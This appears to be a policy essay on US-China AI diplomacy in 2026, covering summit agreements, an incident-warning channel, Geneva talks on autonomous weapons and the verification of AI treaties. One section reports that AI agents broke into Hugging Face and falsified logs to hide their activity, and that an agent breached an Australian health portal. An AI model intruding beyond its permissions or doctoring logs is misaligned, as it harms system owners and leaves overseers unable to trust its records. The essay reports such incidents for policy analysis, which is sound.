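The chip rule did not stop the two governments from talking. In November 2026, three days after the rule was announced, Xi met Trump and called for closer communication on the dangers of AI. The two governments therefore kept talks on AI risks separate from a dispute about AI itself, but they might not do so in a dispute about Taiwan. Beijing suspended climate talks over Taiwan in August 2022, and Xi also told Trump to do "the right thing" on that issue or risk setbacks in the relationship.

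### What Beijing proposes

China has published more plans for global AI governance than the United States has. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh list a Global AI Governance Initiative, a Global AI Governance Action Plan, two versions of a safety framework that address loss of control, and a proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Beijing wants the United Nations at the centre of this governance. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, repeated that position shortly after the Washington summit of September 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

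Chinese leaders also talk about AI as something to share. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI could be an international public good, and in the same speech urged China to master advanced chips for itself. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 he warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices". He has since proposed a community for open-source AI within BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.

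Access to AI isn't a public good in the usual sense, because a supplier can cut customers off, as the United States does with its chip controls. Avoiding a catastrophe is a public good, but Xi's proposals mostly concern access, and China would probably gain relative power by providing it. Countries that build their services on Chinese models become less dependent on American ones, and a UN system would give more influence to developing countries, many of which have good relations with Beijing.

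Wider access can also make AI less safe. Once a developer publishes an open model, nobody can recall it, and users can remove its safeguards. Bessent has said that the US-China talks could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Open models are one of the most likely ways for those capabilities to spread, and Chinese companies publish many of the best ones. If China committed to withholding dangerous models, Beijing would therefore lose some foreign influence and Chinese companies would lose some users.

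The Chinese government presents development and safety as aims it can balance. Its 2025 action plan calls for more computing infrastructure, open sharing and common safety standards, but not for developers to slow down. With no example of China accepting slower progress to avoid a catastrophe, the government seems to have dismissed the trade-off between development and safety.

China requires its AI companies to label AI-generated content, and many must pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public. American companies faced no equivalent national rule when China introduced these assessments in 2023. The assessments largely concern political content, so they are poor evidence of how Beijing would treat a risk to humanity, but they do show that it will delay its companies' products for something it considers important.

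Outsiders would be unlikely to know if a Chinese general had argued for speed in the same terms as Hegseth, so the comparison between the two governments is somewhat biased in China's favour.

### From Lima to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and announced no second round. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima that November and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

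The statement required little of the United States, which had made human control its official policy in 2022. It was a bigger step for China, which had not publicly stated that position before. Neither state gave up a weapon, and the statement included no way to verify compliance. It also left both militaries free to use AI in the systems that warn a president of an attack, where a false alarm could mislead the person deciding whether to launch. Neither government had to choose between AI leadership and safety, since neither is known to have wanted to let a machine launch nuclear weapons.

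In September 2026 Chinese and American negotiators discussed AI alongside trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi visited Washington a few days later, and the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. These agreements were part of what Beijing called an eight-point consensus, which also included an arrangement to cut tariffs on $30 billion of trade.

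*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said they would meet by November. The White House also said the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, Mint reported, and Guo continued to call the talks an artificial intelligence dialogue.

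The name hardly matters, but the difference shows the risk of relying on one government's account of what the other accepted. The American side also described the November talks as the first, while Beijing called them the next round, perhaps because it counted the September discussions.

Bessent gave more detail on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said he expected the governments to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). They were also setting up a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI.

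Rivals can discuss all these topics without giving anything up. Neither government wants terrorists to have biological weapons or its own AI agents to run out of control, and comparing test methods need not slow either country down. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States is ahead, he said, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

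### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent had said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session there, so the November round may have been just part of the presidents' conversation. The two presidents met for about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and also discussed trade, farming, Iran and Taiwan.

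On television the next day, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". According to VOA, no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. In the Chinese account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and ensure it always remains under human control. The accounts are compatible, but only the American one mentions military decisions.

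Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". If so, neither state gave up relative power by making it. But human control can be a military disadvantage when speed matters. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an enemy does.

Suppose an officer needs 30 seconds to check a machine's recommendation. The check would take up 5 per cent of the ten minutes a president might have to respond to a reported missile launch, but a ship with 20 seconds to stop an incoming missile would not have time for it. Navies have therefore used automatic guns to stop such missiles for decades.

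The agreement can't apply literally to every military decision, so its effect depends on what counts as "major". A rule that covers only the decision to start a war would be a small military handicap, but requiring a person to approve each target in a battle between drones could be a large one, especially for the side that obeys the rule. Liao also thought that commanders under pressure might rely on the machine's advice even if the final decision were formally theirs.

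Analysts disagree about whether meetings like this achieve anything. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, thought the three Trump-Xi summits of 2026 had served Xi's aim of dragging things out and continuing to talk. He was judging the whole relationship, in which trade plays a larger part than AI. Before Shenzhen, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University said the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country saw the risks. The presidents may have had that conversation. Other experts had hoped they would exchange information about recent incidents, but there is no public sign that they did.

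### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

In the same week, governments met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The meeting was a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties normally decide by consensus.

On 4 September, experts agreed on elements for a future instrument but left open whether it would be binding, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). Le Poidevin (2026) reported that opposition from the United States and Russia made agreement on rules for autonomous weapons doubtful.

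Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on 16 November, demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that the United States proposed non-binding guidelines, which would take five years to write. Brazil, Austria and five other countries wanted to start negotiating rules but did not succeed. In the final compromise, countries agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

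Most governments favoured a binding instrument on killer robots. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 such countries, according to Edwards's *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed one, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

American and Chinese positions on earlier texts are mixed:

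| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action on military AI, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| American declaration on military AI, 2023 | Wrote it | Did not endorse |
| Blueprint on military AI, Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2025 | Voted against | Abstained |
| Summit text on military AI, A Coruña, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

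None of these texts was legally binding, so a government could easily look responsible by endorsing one. A refusal may be more informative, because it suggests that the government wanted to avoid even a weak precedent. The United States endorsed both summit texts under Biden and refused to endorse the next one under Trump, so the change of president probably explains the shift better than any change in the weapons.

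The 2025 UN resolution called on countries to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". Stop Killer Robots (2025) reports that 156 states supported the resolution. China abstained, which fits its usual position of supporting a ban on fully autonomous weapons but defining them narrowly. In a 2022 paper, China listed features of an unacceptable weapon, one of which was that no human could stop it once it had started. A drone that chose its own target would not fit that description if its operator could recall it. China could therefore accept such a ban without giving up much that its armed forces are likely to want.

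The American position in Geneva is best classified as resisting a trade-off, because the administration accepts that humans should control major uses of force but opposed a binding rule that might restrict its own weapons. The Los Angeles Times interprets both Russia and the United States as wanting more freedom to develop such weapons. American officials argue that the existing laws of war already apply to any weapon, but they could have held that view and still put Bessent's principle into a treaty.

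The positions taken in Geneva and Shenzhen do not strictly contradict each other, because a ban on autonomous weapons would cover an individual drone strike, and Bessent was talking about major operations. His unwritten promise lets the United States decide which of its operations are major, while a treaty would require it to agree on a definition with other countries.

### Did the 2026 incidents change anything?

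During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 agents (AI programs that act on their own) built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Apparently no one in Washington had intended the private company's software to enter a foreign government's system.

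The incidents probably helped put runaway agents on the diplomatic agenda. The statement in Lima was about nuclear weapons, but less than three months after the Hugging Face attack, Bessent listed uncontrollable agents among the subjects for talks with China. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country was a likely reason to use the new channel. The timing isn't proof, though, because Trump and Xi also wanted results to announce at their summit, and a warning channel was an easy one to achieve.

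There is less evidence that the incidents changed what either government was willing to give up. Afterwards, the United States opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons and tightened its chip controls, and Trump spoke against international regulation of AI. Bessent still presented the American lead as a defence against Chinese models, although the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian portal used American models, so a longer lead over China would not have stopped them. Beijing seems to have made no new offer to restrain its own developers.

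A channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent shut down a Chinese power grid, leaders in Beijing might assume the US military had attacked. A prompt warning would give them another explanation. In 1971, Washington and Moscow similarly promised to tell each other about accidents that might set off a nuclear weapon. But a government that had attacked deliberately could also claim its agent had escaped, so the recipient would need some way to check the claim.

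The two governments also have to learn about an incident before they can report it. Triolo said both would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a common threshold for telling the other country. A 2025 California law requires some developers to report critical safety incidents, but to a state office that has no role in warning Beijing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the threshold to be serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in might not have met that threshold.

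The channel must also work when relations are bad. In February 2023, after American forces shot down the Chinese balloon, Beijing refused Lloyd Austin's request for a call with his Chinese counterpart. Triolo thought an AI channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that whether it survived would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

Protecting information will be difficult because a useful report can also help a rival. An engineer in Shanghai who knows exactly how an American AI agent escaped can block it more easily, but may also learn how to build a better hacking tool. The NSA faces a similar problem when it decides whether to disclose a software flaw. A simple warning that an agent has escaped, with a list of the systems it has reached, would reveal much less. Officials would need to agree in advance on what a warning should contain, because even the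 company may not know what its agents have done in the first hours of an incident.

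## Which AI agreements would cost a state little relative power?

A government can warn a rival about an escaped AI agent without giving up much. If it agrees to stop training more powerful systems, it gives up some of the AI it could have built, and it may also have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Most other AI agreements would require it to give up more than it would by sending a warning, but less than it would by stopping training.

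Ranked from cheapest to most costly in relative power, the main kinds look roughly like this:

| Agreement | What a rival could learn | Is the burden equal? | How would others notice cheating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared terms for risks | Almost nothing | Yes, unless one side writes the definitions | There is little to cheat on |
| Incident warnings | That a system failed, and perhaps how | The country using more AI has more to report | Victims abroad may notice an unreported incident |
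| Safety research | Little from work on verification, more from training methods | The side that knows more gives more | It is hard to tell whether a partner is holding back |
| Evaluation methods | How to draw out a model's dangerous abilities | The side with better tests gives more | Others can repeat a test, but not on a hidden model |
| Keeping dangerous abilities from non-state groups | Little | It falls mostly on companies that publish open models | Anyone can test a published model, but theft is harder to see |
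| Limits on military uses | How weapons and commanders make decisions | It falls on the side that relies more on automation | Very hard, because software is easy to hide or change |
| Caps or pauses on frontier training | Where data centres are, and perhaps what they do | It depends on the level of the cap | Satellites, suppliers' records and inspectors |

An agreement's details can change where it ranks. For example, the promise Biden and Xi made in Lima to keep nuclear launches under human control limits a military use of AI, but neither country gave up much relative power by making it.

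### Shared terms and warnings

Two governments can agree on which abilities are dangerous, or on what counts as an incident, without explaining how any of their systems work. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) favours topics like these because they reveal few technical secrets. The United States might also learn from China's experience with incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it.

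Definitions can still favour the side that writes them. If "incident" means physical damage, a company whose agents only steal data does not have to report the theft. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues consider such abuse of standards the exception, but they give an example in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). Chinese companies promoted international telecoms standards that suited them, and foreign firms in China then had to follow those standards.

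States would give up slightly more relative power by agreeing to warn each other of AI incidents, as the United States and China have begun to arrange. The country with more AI agents in use will have more failures to report, and its rival will learn which kinds of agent fail. Cheating is easiest to notice when an agent reaches computers abroad, because the victims can compare what they found with what the other government told them, but a failure that stays inside one country may never become known.

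### Research that rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues assessed joint safety research with a rival state for four risks. The research could advance AI everywhere, including its harmful uses. It could also help the rival more than the state itself, expose other secrets such as weak points in a power grid, or let the rival plant a hidden flaw. They judged research on verification and work on shared protocols less risky than shared infrastructure and evaluations. They based this on reasoning about each area and did not compare the benefits, so a riskier area might still be worth more.

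Joint research on verification would cost a state little relative power because a method for confirming how much computing a company used doesn't help anyone build a better model. One partner could secretly build in a flaw that would let it fake compliance later, but the two sides could guard against this by publishing the design and paying outsiders to look for flaws. American and Soviet scientists did similar work in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to improve their checks on underground testing.

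Sharing evaluations is more likely to help a rival. To find out whether a model could help someone attack a power station, testers have to draw out its best performance, and a rival can use the same techniques to improve its own models. For example, telling a model to think step by step greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their systems. A test for a dangerous ability also lets anyone who wants that ability measure their progress towards it. Tests for false or biased answers carry much less risk, but they are less relevant to a catastrophe. Early experiments suggest that one side could run the other's test without seeing the questions, which would reduce the problem.

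Experts from rival countries can at least agree on what to study. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to a joint list of research priorities. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. The priorities include tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, shared reports of serious cyber incidents, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The organisers argued that sharing much of this work would put the parties at little or no competitive disadvantage, at least outside sensitive intellectual property.

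None of the contributors could commit a government, however, and some topics on the list would require a state to give up more relative power than others. For example, the list includes a call for harder tests of AI's ability to attack computers. States could agree that the world needs such tests without revealing anything, but exchanging the tests could help both sides build better hacking tools.

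### Safety knowledge that improves capability

RAND's broader worry is that many safety techniques also make AI more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that earn better ratings. The technique can teach a model to respect freedom and equality, or to repeat Chinese Communist Party ideology. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would particularly help Chinese developers who are short of advanced chips.

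Safer systems may also encourage riskier use. To take invented figures, if a new method halves the chance of an accident per use, but an army then uses its AI system three times as often, accidents rise by 50 per cent. RAND fears that more controllable AI could spread through China's armed forces in this way while still unreliable.

How much a state loses by sharing depends on what its rival already knows. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety. An agreement that covered published work would therefore reveal very little. Unpublished methods from AI companies are more sensitive. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of them eventually, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. This is a good reason to leave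 such methods out of an agreement, but a much weaker reason to leave out verification research, which does little to make a model more capable.

### When the United States shared nuclear locks

The United States faced a similar choice with permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s but later declined to share such locks with China and Pakistan.

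The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied why American cooperation on nuclear safety succeeded with some countries and failed with others. According to Hatz's summary, Ding concludes that the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides both matter. Early locks on nuclear weapons were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. More complex devices require engineers from both countries to work together closely, and each side risks exposing secrets.

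RAND adds that American and Soviet specialists had a history of contact, while the lack of such contact hampered cooperation with China and Pakistan. American officials also feared that better locks on Pakistan's weapons would lead it to keep them closer to ready for use, which could have increased the overall danger.

The cases are too few to show how much each factor mattered. The locks grew more complex in the same decades that the potential partners changed, so the effect of complexity is hard to separate from the effect of trust.

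The distinction between simple and complex devices is still useful for AI. An engineer could explain in a sentence why an agent should not be able to edit its own logs, so that advice would be as easy to share as the early locks. A method for detecting deception inside one company's model is much harder to share, because the partner might have to study the model itself.

If earlier contact helps, the present trend is discouraging. The United States and China jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. According to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, though experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

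### Unequal burdens

An agreement that places a small burden on states overall can still burden one side much more than the other. A ban on publishing models that could help terrorists make biological weapons would mainly restrict the Chinese companies that lead in open models. By common estimates, open models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so the ban might begin to affect those companies within a year of an American company developing a model that dangerous. American companies would have to prevent the theft of their closed models, but they have good reason to do that anyway.

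Cheating on the ban would be unusually easy to notice because anyone can download an open model and test it. A government that secretly gave a closed model to a friendly militia would be much harder to catch.

The level of a cap on training determines which state gives up more. Suppose American companies could train a model with 10 units of computing and Chinese companies with 6. A cap of 5 would reduce the American maximum by 5 units and the Chinese maximum by 1. A cap of 8 would reduce the American maximum by 2 and leave the Chinese maximum unchanged for now. Washington might object to either cap. Beijing might object to a freeze at existing levels, which would keep the American lead at 10 to 6. A cap on computing also favours the side with better methods.

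Boudreaux, whose work Hatz reviews, concludes from the failed nuclear plan of 1946 that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. He thinks the later nuclear non-proliferation treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. If he is right, an AI cap may have to wait until both governments think a race would leave them vulnerable too.

### The inspection problem

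Even a fair cap needs a way to detect violations. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a pause might be unworkable without verification, even if it suited both states.

States seldom agree to limit weapons, although arming is expensive for everyone. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see how to defeat the state they are inspecting. Fear of cheating is not a sufficient explanation, they argue, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors look wherever they liked. A workable deal has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal.

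These two requirements can conflict. Suppose, using invented figures, that a state would gain 6 by cheating undetected and lose 4 if caught. It would expect to lose by cheating if the chance of detection were above 60 per cent. Satellites and spies alone provide a 30 per cent chance. Inspections can raise it, but every extra 10 percentage points gives the inspecting state military information worth 1. The inspecting state gets 4 from the deal, so it will break the deal once the information is worth more than 4.

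- In this case the inspecting state keeps the deal as long as the chance of detection stays below 70 per cent. Any level between 60 and 70 per cent works for both sides.
- Now suppose the site also houses a secret military system, so that every extra 10 points gives the inspecting state information worth 2. The upper limit falls to 50 per cent, and no level of inspection works.
- If cheating at the same site would gain only 3, a 43 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it, and a deal is possible again.

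The last case explains why, according to Coe and Vaynman, a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less inspection than a complete ban. A few hidden bombs matter much less if both sides already have a hundred. For the same reason, a cap that left both countries with powerful AI would need less inspection than a ban on all advanced training.

In their model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The other state would see a violation immediately and could respond as it would have without a deal. The size of the prize in a race to superintelligence would therefore not rule out an agreement by itself.

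Coe and Vaynman support the theory with three cases. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, and the great powers had most success in limiting large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, even though Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Part of the evidence is what officials said at the time, and an official who opposes inspections for another reason can always blame spying.

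The theory suggests that limits on military AI will be very hard to check. A warship is large and looks nothing like a civilian vessel, but two drones that look identical can run different software, so that one waits for human approval before it attacks and the other does not. An operator could quickly switch a drone from one version to the other. An inspector would have to study the code to tell them apart, and would then learn how the drone chooses targets and perhaps how to fool it. The technology's civilian value adds to the difficulty. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that governments want to limit military competition without losing useful civilian technology.

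### Checking data centres and chips

The training of advanced AI is easier to find than a drone's software, because it requires large buildings, many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes several ways to find hidden data centres or watch known ones:

- satellite and aerial images, including infrared images that show heat;
- records from the companies that supply chips and other specialised parts;
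- security cameras, which data centres already use, to show whether anyone moves or tampers with the chips;
- checks of building designs, like those the IAEA makes at nuclear sites, to rule out secret rooms;
- visits to suspicious sites.

These tools exist, but governments have not yet used them to enforce an AI treaty. More precise methods are mostly proposals or early research. Engineers could design chips that help confirm how a company uses them, or fit existing chips with a secure processor and a tamper-proof case. Cryptography might let a company prove that it trained a model as it claimed without revealing the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also suggests AI inspectors that could review secret material without passing it on, though both sides would have to trust them. The paper predicts that governments will rely heavily on low-tech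 methods if they need verification soon.

Low-tech methods can show roughly how many chips a country has and where they are, but they reveal much less about what the chips are doing. They are therefore better suited to enforcing limits on the size of data centres than limits on what models can do. Rules on how companies use a finished model would be harder still to enforce, because inspectors would have to know about every running copy.

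A limit on size may also become harder to enforce over time. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,000 of the same chips in five years. Inspectors would then have to visit many smaller sites to have the same chance of catching a violation, and would risk seeing more secrets.

China and the United States would have different secrets to protect from inspectors. Coe and Vaynman expect a closed state to lose more from inspections than an open one, because it has more to hide. This suggests that China would lose more, but American companies may have more valuable training methods. Those companies could also block an agreement at home. In the 1990s, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets. *Domestic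 frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites that episode in arguing that inspectors should visit only the largest groups of chips, under rules designed to protect trade secrets.

Better design could reduce the conflict between verification and secrecy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building AI data centres away from military sites and other data centres, so that inspectors come across fewer unrelated secrets. This would help more with new buildings than with existing ones. Governments could also limit the equipment inspectors bring. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over each other's territory only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution.

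Some proposals combine inspections with spying. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would create an agency to support the two countries' own monitoring with information such as inspection results. It borrows a Cold War rule that neither side may interfere with the other's satellites. Spies can also tell inspectors where to look, but an agency that detects cheating may still be unable to stop it. In 1993 the IAEA used foreign intelligence to demand a special inspection in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

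### Early rules and late ones

*A theory of international technology regulation* (Rabitz, 2025) gives governments a reason not to wait too long for verification to improve. When a technology is new, a few countries control most of it and nobody knows much about its effects, so states want different things and agree only on weak rules. Stronger agreements become easier as the technology spreads and people understand it better. But by then the lock-in that Rendall describes for nuclear weapons has begun, and Rabitz thinks it extends to the first rules as well as the technology. Later treaties tend to make those rules legally binding without changing much of what they require.

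Synthetic biology, the design or redesign of living things, is his example of the early stage. A few industrialised countries and China do most of the research. Poorer countries want access to the technology or protection from its risks, while the United States opposes rules that would burden its industry. So far this has produced mostly guidelines and other non-binding decisions.

His example of the later stage is nuclear power. Within about a year of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, governments agreed to treaties on warning other countries of accidents and providing emergency help. They added a treaty on reactor safety in 1994. These treaties largely gave legal force to existing standards and practices, and the safety treaty's rules on reporting and review remained weak.

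Lock-in may not be the whole explanation. Governments may not have wanted foreigners to supervise their reactors, and they could have felt the same way in the 1950s. Rabitz compares the actual treaties with the stricter ones he thinks states would have adopted without lock-in, but nobody can observe what states would have done.

For AI, he points to deep uncertainty about the risks and to the concentration of research in a few places. That concentration may be less of an obstacle between the United States and China, since both have advanced AI companies. A narrower gap between them could make terms easier to agree on, but it could also make an agreement harder to keep, because in the race models near-equal rivals are the most tempted to cut corners.

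Rabitz also accepts that linking issues can sometimes overcome an unequal burden. Washington could, for example, sell China more chips in return for restraint in publishing open models. This would help limit the danger from open models, but the chips would add to China's computing power and make a cap on training harder to negotiate.

### Do cheap agreements miss the main danger?

Warning channels and shared definitions don't stop anyone from building a system they can't control. If Rabitz is right that early rules persist, starting with such agreements could even be harmful. The first treaties after Chernobyl dealt with the aftermath of accidents and did nothing to prevent them. An AI agreement limited to warnings might set a similar pattern, and governments could point to it whenever critics asked for more.

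This objection is largely right about the direct effects of agreements that barely change relative power. Their indirect effects are harder to judge. The history of nuclear locks suggests that early contact between specialists makes later cooperation easier, but governments willing to talk might have cooperated anyway. US-China talks on AI are too recent to settle the question.

Some agreements that take little relative power from a state would do more than others to make a more demanding one, such as a pause in AI development, possible. A common vocabulary would make a pause about as hard to verify as it is now. Joint research on counting chips, followed by a trial inspection of a data centre that does no military work, would address verification, which is one of the main obstacles to a pause. Neither the United States nor China would have to limit its own AI first, and each could choose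 a site with few secrets. A trial would also show how much inspectors learn by accident. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that an inspection agency would begin with American allies and without China, which would be easier to arrange but would leave out the rival that most worries the US government. If the two governments could not agree on how to inspect even one ordinary data centre, a verified cap on frontier training would be out of reach for the time being.
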